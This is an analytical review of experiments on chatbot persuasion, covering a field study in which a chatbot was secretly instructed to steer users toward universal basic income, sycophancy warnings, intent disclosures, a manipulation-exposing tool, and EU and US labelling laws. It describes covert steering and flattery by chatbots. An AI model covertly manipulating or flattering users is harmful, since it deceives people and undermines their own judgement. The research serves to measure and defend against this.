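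The experiment gives little information about whether repetition helps a stealth campaign. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings, but one extra brief mention is a small difference. The interval is also wide enough to include a doubling of the effect as predicted openings rise from the average to one standard deviation above it.

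The models and the secrecy don't seem to have been the main obstacles to influence. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, one conversation about UBI shifted attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. During the four weeks of familiarisation, the researchers had also paid all participants to discuss social media and mental health with the chatbot. They had secretly instructed it to tell some participants that social media benefits mental health and to give others a balanced account. The one-sided instruction shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later, 0.10 remained, but by nine weeks the effect was no longer detectable. So a chatbot with a hidden aim can have several times the influence found in the main UBI experiment if people are already discussing the topic it is trying to influence.

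### Noticing persuasion and still being moved

The overt conversation changed people's views most, and people also recognised the attempt to persuade them most clearly there. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher for bias, than the control group rated its chat about autumn. People can evidently recognise that a chatbot is one-sided and trying to persuade them, and still change their minds a good deal.

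Noticing the persuasion may still have reduced its influence. The two kinds of persuasion also differed in length, directness and timing, and any of these could have outweighed a loss caused by suspicion. If suspicion had halved the influence of the overt conversation, for example, the same arguments would have moved unsuspecting people by 0.72, and the experiment would have produced the same results. To measure the effect of suspicion, researchers have to keep the arguments the same and change only what people know about the chatbot. The experiments with partisan messages and intent disclosures did this, and influence fell by a quarter to a half.

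Some people also noticed the stealth persuasion, though ratings of persuasion and bias rose by only 0.13 and 0.12. Trust in the platform did not fall detectably (0.026, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.087). The stealth effect was 0.060 among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among those who had not, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

People in the stealth group were less willing to keep using the platform and less willing to recommend it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. Velez and colleagues infer that steering users hurts a company commercially, and that steering them more forcefully would hurt it more. They tested the second point by generating overtly persuasive replies to users' real messages, then scoring all the replies with a model trained to predict which answers users prefer. The stealth replies scored 0.41 standard deviations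 higher than the overt ones. But the evidence that users would leave is weak. The drop in willingness only just reached significance after the researchers corrected for the number of questions, and people in the stealth group did not detectably send fewer messages. They were also earning $4 for each week in which they had ten conversations, which would have kept many of them there anyway.

### The difficulty of getting attention

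Unlike a chatbot company, campaigns and foreign governments have to find an audience before they can persuade anyone. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the expense of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but a much smaller one than the near-zero cost of generating the words would suggest. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will still consume relatively little political news even if AI use becomes widespread.

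Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for real effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. A few campaigns had used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Hackenburg and colleagues had shown that AI could out-persuade professional canvassers, but only among people who had agreed to talk.

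Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons, an advertisement made with AI isn't a conversation, and nobody could detect a half-point swing caused by chatbots in these figures. The record of foreign influence operations provides more direct evidence. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. However, that report dates from 2024, and the operators it covers had to attract strangers on social media, whereas a company that alters its own chatbot already has millions of users.

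Experiments can also understate what AI can do. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a case in which a model did better in the world than in testing. OpenAI contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions, and the accounts changed minds at about the 98th percentile of real users. Some of the accounts invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor, which few ethics committees would allow in an experiment. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. The Reddit case also fits Simon's argument in one respect, since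 the forum's users had already offered their attention.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Political conversations make up a small share of chatbot use, though the share depends on what counts as political and on the date. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data from April and May 2026, found that politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primary elections in May, the political share rose by about a fifth.

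Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used a broader definition and a sample of 250,000 conversations from late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity before the 2024 election peaked at just over 1% of use across the company's products.

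These percentages make political influence look rarer than it is because they count conversations rather than people. In the field experiment, UBI came up in only 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations but with 60% of its members, who averaged about 65 conversations each over two months. At that rate of use, a subject found in 5.75% of conversations would come up nearly four times per person, and one found in 0.51% would come up once for every three people. But ordinary users may have fewer conversations than the participants, who were paid to have ten a week. Those who raise politics are also probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

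### What a more determined company could do

The field experiment tested a mild form of stealth persuasion. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and deliberately restrained it to avoid arousing suspicion. A company could also train its model to persuade, which the UK AI Security Institute counts, along with prompting, among the strongest ways to make a chatbot more persuasive. But training alone might not achieve much in this setting. If it made the chatbot 50% more persuasive, the stealth effect would rise only from 0.034 to about 0.05, unless the chatbot also brought up the topic more often or argued at greater length.

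A company could also push a general political outlook instead of a single policy, which would give it far more chances to influence users. People on the researchers' platform rarely discussed abortion (0.04% of conversations) or immigration (0.3%), but a slant that affected answers on crime, taxes, schools and the news could reach most users repeatedly. Velez and colleagues reply that outsiders could detect a general slant more easily, by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political. Such audits can protect users who don't notice the slant, but someone has to carry them out.

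Paying participants to use the platform probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. But the participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more guarded than a company's customers would be.

Velez and colleagues accept that even a small effect could matter in a close election. Their estimate for the hypothetical vote was one percentage point, with an interval that includes zero. If 30% of voters used a chatbot that moved its users by one point in the same direction, the overall result would change by 0.3 points. That would decide very few elections, but it would cost the company almost nothing. The effect might also be larger for the side that is easier to argue. In the field experiment, people who opposed UBI moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it, while people who supported it moved 0.022 away.

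### When users ask for advice

The case for little influence is weakest where users raise the subject themselves. Anthropic reports that users were far more likely to seek Claude's help comparing the choices or picking one in contests with little publicity, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Someone who asks about a county judge probably has no firm opinion and few other sources of information. A reader commenting on *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* suggests that information may change preferences more when people seek it out, because they tend to ask about what they are unsure of. No experiment described here tests this, because researchers chose the topic in all the political ones.

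Shoppers who ask a chatbot which product to buy also give it an opportunity to influence them. So do people who describe a quarrel and ask who was right, and a flattering chatbot can influence them without changing the subject. A shortage of such opportunities limited the stealth chatbot, but this gives little reassurance about flattery in personal advice.

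## Whether warnings change trust more than influence

The best-known evidence for a gap between how people perceive a chatbot and how much it influences them comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' test of sycophancy warnings. The warnings significantly lowered people's ratings of the chatbot but did not significantly lower their belief that they had been in the right. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the effects being compared were almost the same size and the experiment was too small to tell them apart.

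### Comparing the two effects directly

The shorter warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations (p = 0.035) and belief in being right by 0.08 (p = 0.15). The longer one, which added a sentence about harms, lowered them by 0.11 and 0.09. With about 650 people in each group, an effect must be roughly 0.11 standard deviations to be significant, so these results fall close to the threshold on either side.

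The p-values for the longer warning probably exaggerate the contrast. An effect of 0.11 in groups of this size should have a p-value of about 0.05, but Ibrahim and colleagues report values between 0.010 and 0.012 for three such effects, including the one on objectivity. They do not explain the difference. The p-values for the shorter warning are about as expected.

A direct test looks at the difference between the two effects, which for the shorter warning is 0.11 − 0.08 = 0.03. Each effect has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.055. Because the same people answered both questions, the standard error of the difference also depends on r, the correlation between their answers:

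0.055 × √(2 − 2r).

If r were 0.3, this would be 0.065, and the interval would run from −0.10 to 0.16. Objectivity could have fallen much more than belief, or somewhat less.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how much further ratings fell than influence did. For willingness to repair, a fall in influence means people became more willing.

| Effects compared | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with harms |
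|---|---|---|
| Perceived objectivity and belief in being right | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Moral trust and belief in being right | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Perceived objectivity and willingness to repair | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Moral trust and willingness to repair | 0.12 | 0.17 |

A difference has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant if the answers are uncorrelated, or 0.11 if their correlation is 0.5. Only the 0.17 difference is clearly significant. But it is the largest of eight differences and was chosen after seeing the results, so it is more a reason to run another experiment than a finding.

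The evidence for a gap is stronger when the warning's effects on moral trust and belief are each expressed as a share of flattery's effect in the live experiment of Cheng and colleagues. The share that the shorter warning removed was 54 percentage points larger for moral trust than for belief. Because both experiments contribute error, a rough interval for this difference runs from about zero to 109 points, and whether the difference is significant depends on the correlation between the answers. A gap of this kind is plausible, but the evidence for it is borderline.

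### Applying the researchers' own rule

Influence might still have fallen by a worthwhile amount even if trust fell more. The table compares the upper end of each interval for improvement with Ibrahim and colleagues' limit of 0.15.

| | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label | 0.15 (on the limit) | 0.14 (no meaningful benefit) |
| Sycophancy warning | 0.19 (inconclusive) | 0.17 (inconclusive) |
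| Sycophancy warning with harms | 0.20 (inconclusive) | 0.09 (no meaningful benefit) |

Only one of the four results for the sycophancy warnings meets the rule. None of the intervals excludes zero either, so the experiment doesn't show that the warnings help. These results fit Ibrahim and colleagues' statement that warnings do not "reliably" reduce the influence, but they don't establish the stronger statement that warnings "do not reduce users' susceptibility to its influence".

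Their rule is stricter than many equivalence tests, which use a 90% interval, but using a 90% interval would change little here. The upper ends for belief in being right would be about 0.17 and 0.18, still above the limit.

An inconclusive result was likely if the warnings had a small effect. If the true effect on belief was 0.075, half the limit, an experiment of this size would have a 27% chance of detecting it, a 27% chance of correctly ruling out a meaningful benefit, and a 46% chance of doing neither. The actual estimates, 0.08 and 0.09, are close to 0.075.

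Combining the two sycophancy warnings, which share their main sentence, gives slightly more precise estimates. Compared with no banner, people's belief that they were right fell by about 0.085 (interval roughly −0.18 to 0.01), and their willingness to make amends rose by about 0.025 (upper end of the interval 0.12). The warnings therefore probably had little effect on willingness to make amends, but they may have made people somewhat less sure they were right.

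### Noisy questions and a weak banner

Part of the gap between moral trust and belief could come from the noisier single question about being right. Noise shrinks a standardised effect by the square root of a measure's reliability, which is the share of variation in answers that isn't noise. If the reliability were 0.95 for moral trust and 0.60 for the single question (invented but reasonable figures), the shorter warning's true effects would be

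0.18 / √0.95 = 0.185 and 0.08 / √0.60 = 0.103.

The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so noise would explain about a fifth of it. Noise would explain little of any difference between objectivity and belief, since each is measured with only one question.

The banner may also have been easy to ignore. Ibrahim and colleagues list no question about whether people had read it. If only half the participants took it in, and it didn't affect the others, the shorter warning lowered moral trust by 0.36 and belief by 0.16 among those who did. Ignoring the banner shrinks both effects by the same proportion, so it can't create a gap by itself, but it can make the smaller effect too small for the experiment to detect, which then looks like a gap.

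### How much influence a small fall in trust should remove

Trust could matter and still leave almost no trace in an experiment of this size. Suppose that people whose trust is one standard deviation lower are influenced 0.2 standard deviations less. A warning that lowers trust by 0.18 should then lower influence by only 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect d, researchers need about

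2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people in each group, which is about 12,000 for an effect of 0.036. With 650, the chance of detecting it is about one in ten.

The 0.2 is invented, but Costello and colleagues provide a real estimate. They pooled three experiments on conspiracy beliefs, in which 2,594 people rated their agreement with "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" before the conversation. Compared with a control group, the chatbot lowered belief by 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average in trust, 14.1 points at the average, and 17.4 points one standard deviation above it. Each additional standard deviation of trust therefore goes with about 3.4 points more influence, or 24% of the average effect.

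At that rate, a warning that lowers trust by 0.18 standard deviations should remove about 4% of a chatbot's influence. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, flattery raised people's belief that they were right by about 0.64, so a warning should reduce that effect by less than 0.03. Detecting so small a fall would take around 20,000 people per group. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated falls about three times as large. Their experiment therefore can't show whether trust matters as much as it seems to for conspiracy beliefs or doesn't matter at all.

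This estimate also supports part of the view that influence survives distrust. If the relationship between trust and influence is a straight line, influence would reach zero 6.6 points below average trust, which is off the scale because the whole scale is only six points long. Even people who strongly distrusted AI would therefore be expected to change their minds somewhat.

Applying the estimate to warnings involves some guesswork, because nobody assigned people their level of trust. People who trust new technology may also be more open to evidence, and general trust in AI isn't the same as believing that a particular chatbot is honest. The relationship was also weaker in the newest of the three experiments (1.2 points of belief per point of trust, interval −0.7 to 3.1) than in the older two (2.0 and 3.0), though the differences could be due to chance.

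The evidence on flattery is mixed. In an experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies strengthened people's belief that they were right more when those people had favourable attitudes to AI. This difference remained after they corrected for the number of traits tested, but they could not confirm it in the live experiment. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, the estimated difference between trusting and distrusting users was too imprecise to be informative.

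### Setting the warnings beside those in politics

The political warnings seem far more effective than the sycophancy warnings, but comparing them requires a common unit, so the table shows the share of the original influence that each warning removed. For the sycophancy warnings, the original influence is the difference between Cheng and colleagues' flattering and disapproving chatbots, treated as exact. The first two rows come from DiGiuseppe and Robison and from Orchinik and Rand.

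| Warning and outcome | Influence removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger partisan message, economic beliefs | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| AI literacy warnings, political opinions | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| Sycophancy warning, belief in being right | 13% | −5% to 30% |
| Sycophancy warning with harms, belief in being right | 14% | −3% to 31% |
| Sycophancy warning, willingness to repair | 23% | −19% to 65% |
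| Sycophancy warning with harms, willingness to repair | −4% | −46% to 35% |

On these figures, the sycophancy warnings did not halve flattery's effect on participants' belief that they were right, but they could have reduced it by as much as the partisan message reduced influence on economic beliefs. The intervals for willingness to repair are too wide to support much of a conclusion.

The baseline matters a great deal, however, because some of the 0.64 is probably the disapproving chatbot's own influence. If half of it was, flattery raised belief by 0.32 compared with a neutral chatbot, and the two warnings removed 25% and 28% of that, about the same share as with the partisan messages. The upper ends of the intervals would then be around 60%. The numbers are compatible with warnings working about equally well in the sycophancy and political experiments, although people often treat the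 two as contradicting each other.

### Why trust ratings can't explain the influence

Researchers often use mediation analysis to test whether trust causes influence. They estimate how much a warning changes trust (a) and how strongly trust is correlated with influence among people who saw the same warning (b), then multiply the two. The product is supposed to be the part of the warning's effect that works through trust. Randomly assigning warnings justifies a causal reading of a but not of b, because people who saw the same warning still differ in trust for reasons the researchers didn't control.

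The problem is worse when people rate their trust after the conversation, as they did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Someone who comes away convinced they are right has a reason to think well of the chatbot that agreed with them. Cheng and colleagues' results show that this can happen, since flattery raised both trust and belief.

Suppose trust has no effect on belief, but people who are more convinced rate the chatbot as more trustworthy, giving b = 0.4. With a = −0.18, the analysis attributes 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072 of the fall in belief to trust. That is 90% of the 0.08 fall that the shorter warning produced, even though trust, by assumption, caused none of it.

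Comparing only people who ended up with equal trust doesn't help, because those who still trust a chatbot highly after reading a warning were probably unusually trusting to begin with. They aren't comparable with equally trusting people who saw no warning. Adjusting for trust before the conversation, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did, gives a more precise estimate of how the message changed trust, but it doesn't show that trust measured later affected beliefs.

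A mediation analysis can also miss a role for trust. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training. This exercise made them less likely to be persuaded by AI but had almost no effect on their trust in AI (β = −0.01), and their trust did not predict whether they were persuaded. As with Orchinik and Rand's warnings, the trust questions may have been too general.

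### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would assign people to either a flattering chatbot or a neutral one and show a warning to half of each group. Researchers could then compare flattery's influence, measured as the difference between the two chatbots' effects, with and without the warning. The neutral chatbot is also needed because a banner that includes the words "even when you are wrong" might make people doubt themselves whatever the chatbot tells them. Ibrahim and colleagues could not have separated this self-doubt from resistance to flattery.

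The researchers would need to ask several questions about participants' belief that they are right, to measure it about as reliably as trust. They would also need to choose their main test in advance, ideally whether the warning removes a larger share of flattery's effect on trust than of flattery's effect on that belief.

If flattery raises belief by 0.32 compared with a neutral chatbot, an experiment would need about 4,900 people, or 1,225 in each of the four groups, to detect a warning that halves this effect. Asking people how right they think they are before the conversation could reduce the total to about 2,500, roughly the size of the existing experiment, if their answers before and after correlate at 0.7. Even then, detecting a warning that removes only a quarter of the effect would take about 10,000 people.

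It is harder to find out whether trust itself affects influence. Liu and colleagues came close with their models labelled American or Chinese, because they asked about trust before the conversation, so the conversation could not have affected the answers. The Chinese label lowered trust (d = 0.26), which by Costello and colleagues' estimate should have reduced influence by about 6%, or 0.6 points, far less than the experiment could detect. A much larger version could test several descriptions that lower trust by different amounts and check whether those that lower trust more also lower influence more. Only a random half of participants should answer the trust questions before the conversation, because being asked whether a chatbot is honest may itself make people suspicious.

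## What people must learn before a chatbot's influence falls

Six kinds of notice have had quite different effects on a chatbot's influence. The table gives changes in ratings in standard deviations and changes in influence as a share of its level without the notice.

| Notice | Tested by | Topic | Ratings of the chatbot | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity label | Ibrahim and colleagues; Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Personal conflicts; British policies | No detectable change | No detectable change on conflicts, negligible change on policies |
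| Sycophancy label | Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Moral trust −0.18, objectivity −0.11 | 13% less, not significant |
| Partisan-bias message | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Economic misconceptions | Persuasiveness of its arguments −0.31 | 28% less |
| General persuasion warning | Orchinik and Rand | American political issues | No detectable change in trust in AI generally | 46% less |
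| Intent disclosure | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | British policies | Warmth −0.22, perceived manipulation +0.36 | About half |
| Announced goal | Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | Not reported | 16% less, not significant |

The 13% figure is for people's belief that they were in the right. The original influence is the difference between a flattering and a disapproving chatbot's effects on that belief.

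The difference between the result for the announced goal and each of the three political results could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of 97% or more that the chatbot kept at least half of its effect despite the announcement. So the announcement probably removed less than half of the chatbot's influence, but it could easily have removed a quarter, about as much as the partisan message did.

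### Whether the warning tells people something new

A notice should have little effect if people already know the information in it. This explains the identity label's small effect well, since people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew they were talking with an AI. Of those shown the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it.

One result for the partisan message also fits the novelty explanation. Among people who saw no message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, perhaps because Republican politicians had already called AI "woke". The message therefore contained more new information for Democrats. It also reduced ChatGPT's influence somewhat more among Democrats, although that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40).

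In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem while developing a tool that exposes manipulation during a chat. When they tested an early version on 12 people, the chatbot was often so obviously manipulative that participants had little interest in the tool's explanations. The researchers made the chatbot subtler for their main experiment.

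Novelty doesn't explain the result for the sycophancy label. People rated the chatbot as less honest and less objective after reading the label, so they learned something from it, yet their belief in being right did not detectably change. Novelty also fits the result for the announced goal poorly, because the standard instructions described the AI only as neutral and non-judgemental. The intent disclosure halved the chatbot's influence even though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told all their participants that it spoke for a campaign promoting the policy. This counts against the objection that announcing the goal added little because a chatbot disputing a conspiracy theory reveals its aim in its first message.

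What a notice says about motive may matter more than whether it is new. DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected notice said that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. It reduced the shift in opinion by about 2%, with a rough interval from a 17% reduction to a 12% increase. Orchinik and Rand's equally general warning said that people can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and it removed nearly half of the influence. An intention to persuade suggests that the chatbot has left out the other side's best arguments, while accidental bias gives readers little idea of what to doubt. The two experiments covered different topics, so the wording may not fully explain the difference in results.

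### Whether the warning makes people argue

Warnings might work by prompting people to think of objections. The partisan message and the intent disclosure made people argue more, while the identity label had little effect.

Counterarguing probably accounts for only part of the intent disclosure's protection against persuasion. The disclosure raised counterarguing by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered support for the policy by 0.25. For counterarguing to explain the whole drop, each extra standard deviation of it would have to lower support by about 0.8 (0.25 / 0.31), which would be an unusually strong link. If each one lowered support by 0.3 instead, a hypothetical but more ordinary value, counterarguing would explain 0.09 of the 0.25, or a little over a third.

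The best evidence that arguing protects people comes from experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung. Participants, who were given no warning, argued less with a supposed AI than with a supposed person, and were persuaded more. With the supposed AI, they openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

Tomaino reports three changes that reduced or removed the supposed AI's advantage. The researchers told some people that the AI was open to persuasion, explicitly asked others to persuade their partner, and sent others a message they couldn't answer. These changes narrow the gap in arguing in different ways, so it is harder to attribute the result to some other feature of the AI label. The result for the one-way message also fits the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, in which readers responded about equally to messages labelled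 as written by AI and by a human. But Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much persuasion depends on arguing.

People may also listen to AI because they don't suspect it of having a motive. Tormala and Lu argue that people are open to opposing messages labelled as AI because they believe AI is better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person would be (Stanford University, 2025). Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them directly contradicts the last of these beliefs, whereas telling them only that it is an AI may reinforce it.

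In an experiment reported by Reason, people who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than those who thought their opponent was human. The researchers suggested that losing to a machine may hurt people's pride less. But they didn't assign those beliefs, so some people may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were good.

The counterarguing explanation doesn't fit the results on conspiracy theories. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, presenting the conversation as a debate should have encouraged people to argue, but it did not detectably weaken the chatbot's influence. The explanation is also untested for the general persuasion warning, because Orchinik and Rand report no measure of arguing.

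### Whether the topic matters

People may defend an attitude differently from a factual belief or an opinion of themselves. There are reasonable arguments on both sides of the death penalty, so a suspicious person can always find a reason not to change their mind. Someone who thinks the moon landing was a hoax has fewer ways to dismiss a good explanation of why the flag appears to wave. Someone who is told they behaved well in a quarrel has a personal interest in believing it. Orchinik and Rand themselves caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

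The partisan message is the clearest exception, because it reduced the chatbot's influence even though most of the economic misconceptions, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves, are largely about facts. The estimated reduction was large on four of the six economic topics and close to zero on the other two, but DiGiuseppe and Robison had too few participants per topic to show that the topics really differed. Topic also can't explain why the identity label and the intent disclosure had such different effects on the same 60 policies.

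Nor does a political topic guarantee that a warning will work, as Marvel and Ju found with labels on sycophantic chatbots in political discussions.

### Whether the chatbot agrees with the user

Marvel and Ju's result suggests that it matters whether the chatbot agrees with the user. People can resist a chatbot that disagrees with them by objecting or simply keeping their opinion, but to resist one that agrees with them, they would have to argue against themselves. This would explain why the sycophancy label had so little effect.

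This explanation doesn't show why announcing the chatbot's goal had no detectable effect, since the chatbot was contradicting people's conspiracy beliefs. It also doesn't show why the identity label failed to reduce the chatbot's influence on views about British policies, since many participants there disagreed with the chatbot.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment partly tests whether agreement makes people less guarded, because the chatbot argued for its assigned policy even to people who already supported it and tried to strengthen their support. If agreement has this effect, the intent disclosure should have affected these supporters less. Initially less supportive people counterargued more and got angrier, but the researchers found no evidence that the disclosure's effect depended on initial support. This is a weak test for flattery, though, because a policy's supporters can accept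 that a campaign is exaggerating without thinking worse of themselves.

### What it takes to correct an influence

No single explanation fits every row, which would make sense if a warning has to meet several conditions at once. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out such conditions in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), a review of research on influences that people would rather not have on their judgement. To correct one, a person has to:

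1. notice the influence
2. want to correct it
3. know its direction and size
4. be able to adjust their judgement.

If any of these is missing, the influence can remain. People who misjudge its size may also overcorrect, or correct for an influence that never existed.

Suppose someone describes a quarrel with their sister to a chatbot, below a banner warning that it may validate them even when they are wrong. Despite the warning, they may not notice the influence, because sympathetic replies feel like understanding. They also have little desire to correct for it, since that would mean giving up a pleasant belief and perhaps apologising. The direction of the correction is clear only if they were wrong, which they can't learn from the banner. A user who wants to discount the replies must still guess how guilty they would have felt without them, and hasn't heard the sister's side.

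Someone who reads that a chatbot has instructions to win them over to a higher minimum wage can more easily correct for its influence. They know that it is trying to influence them and in which direction, and a person who opposes the policy will usually want to resist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also made adjusting easy by asking participants to rate the policy shortly before the conversation, so they could give the same rating again afterward. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how right they thought they were only after the chat, which left them with no earlier rating to return to. Political warnings may therefore look more effective partly because of when the researchers asked their questions.

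None of the notices in the table states how much the chatbot influences people. A person who learns that a chatbot has instructions to change their opinion can't tell from that that it typically moves people by about 13 points out of 100, so they have to guess how much to correct for it. Telling people which side the chatbot is on may add little when its arguments already reveal it. Orchinik and Rand detected no benefit from adding this information to their general warning (p = 0.86).

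DISARM, a tool built by Smith and colleagues, meets more of these conditions. It labels manipulative messages during the conversation, highlights the relevant wording, names the tactic, and explains which hidden incentive it might serve. One person who tried the early version reported "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and said the labels made this more apparent.

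In the main experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, and those who had DISARM moved 78% less towards that objective. They also rated the advice as more biased, and the chatbot as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned. Disclosure can evidently reduce a chatbot's influence in advice as well as politics, at least when the chatbot is steering people towards something they had not planned to do. But the researchers had set the hidden objective themselves, and a tool monitoring somebody else's chatbot would have to infer it.

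Spotting a tactic doesn't always improve people's judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which preparing participants for emotional manipulation made them better at identifying it. They got no better at telling truth from falsehood unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. That evidence comes mainly from static media, so the results may differ for conversations.

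### Discounting too little

People who know that an adviser is biased often discount the advice too little. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of jars of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some participants learned of the second group's conflict of interest. The averages below are approximate.

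| How the adviser earned more | Advice | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made people more sceptical. Their estimates were about $6 below the advice they received, compared with $3 when they didn't know about the conflict. But advisers exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed, so the estimates ended up higher than without disclosure. Their advice was about $8 higher than that of advisers who earned more for accuracy, and the estimates people made after hearing it were about $4 higher, so roughly half of the bias in the advice carried over into the estimates.

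Cain and colleagues suggest that once people have been warned, advisers may exaggerate because they feel entitled to, or because they expect people to discount their advice. The chatbot experiments reveal little about this risk. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately kept the model from knowing which notice a participant had seen. A company's own chatbot could have access to the notice, and training that rewards persuasion could teach it whatever persuades people who have read one. Warnings may therefore protect people less in ordinary use than they did in these experiments.

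### What the laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required an identity label for chatbots since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must ensure that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, circumspect and observant person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission names manipulation at scale among the risks behind these rules.

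The experiments give little reason to expect a label saying that a chatbot is AI to reduce manipulation when people already recognise it as AI. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised the chatbot as AI without a label, so a provider might have claimed the exception to the labelling rule, though the European Commission wants that exception read narrowly. The label should matter more when people would otherwise take the chatbot for a person, as in some frauds. But if Tomaino is right, it could also make people argue less, which would make them easier to persuade.

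EU rules on political advertising come closer to an intent disclosure. Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to carry a label and the name of their sponsor. Campaigns that use personal data to target people must also explain the main targeting criteria. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose it as a model. They add that a disclosure of purpose should be binding and open to audit because it depends on what the operator reports.

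California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also relies mainly on identity labels. The operator of a companion chatbot must state clearly that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable user could mistake it for a human, and must always tell users it knows are minors. By default, it must also remind those minors, at least every three hours of continuous use, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors, which resembles a general warning but mentions neither persuasion nor flattery. The law has other requirements that don't depend on notices, including a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

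New York's S9051B would restrict what the chatbot does. The New York State Senate's text describes it as an act to prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors, though Ibrahim and colleagues cite it alongside SB 243 as an example of legislative interest in warning labels. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the bill would forbid AI companions to flatter users under 18, suggest that they are human, or present their output as personal opinion. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the legislature finished passing the bill on 5 June. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide on it, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

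Unlike the notices in the table, the ban targets the flattery itself. The evidence for this approach is stronger than the evidence for sycophancy labels, since Cheng and colleagues found that people's belief that they were right depended heavily on whether the chatbot approved or disapproved of them. But it is hard to decide how much agreement counts as sycophancy, because a chatbot that tells a teenager they were right will sometimes be correct. The experiments on warnings recruited adults, so they provide no direct evidence about the minors whom both American measures single out.

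### An experiment to separate the explanations

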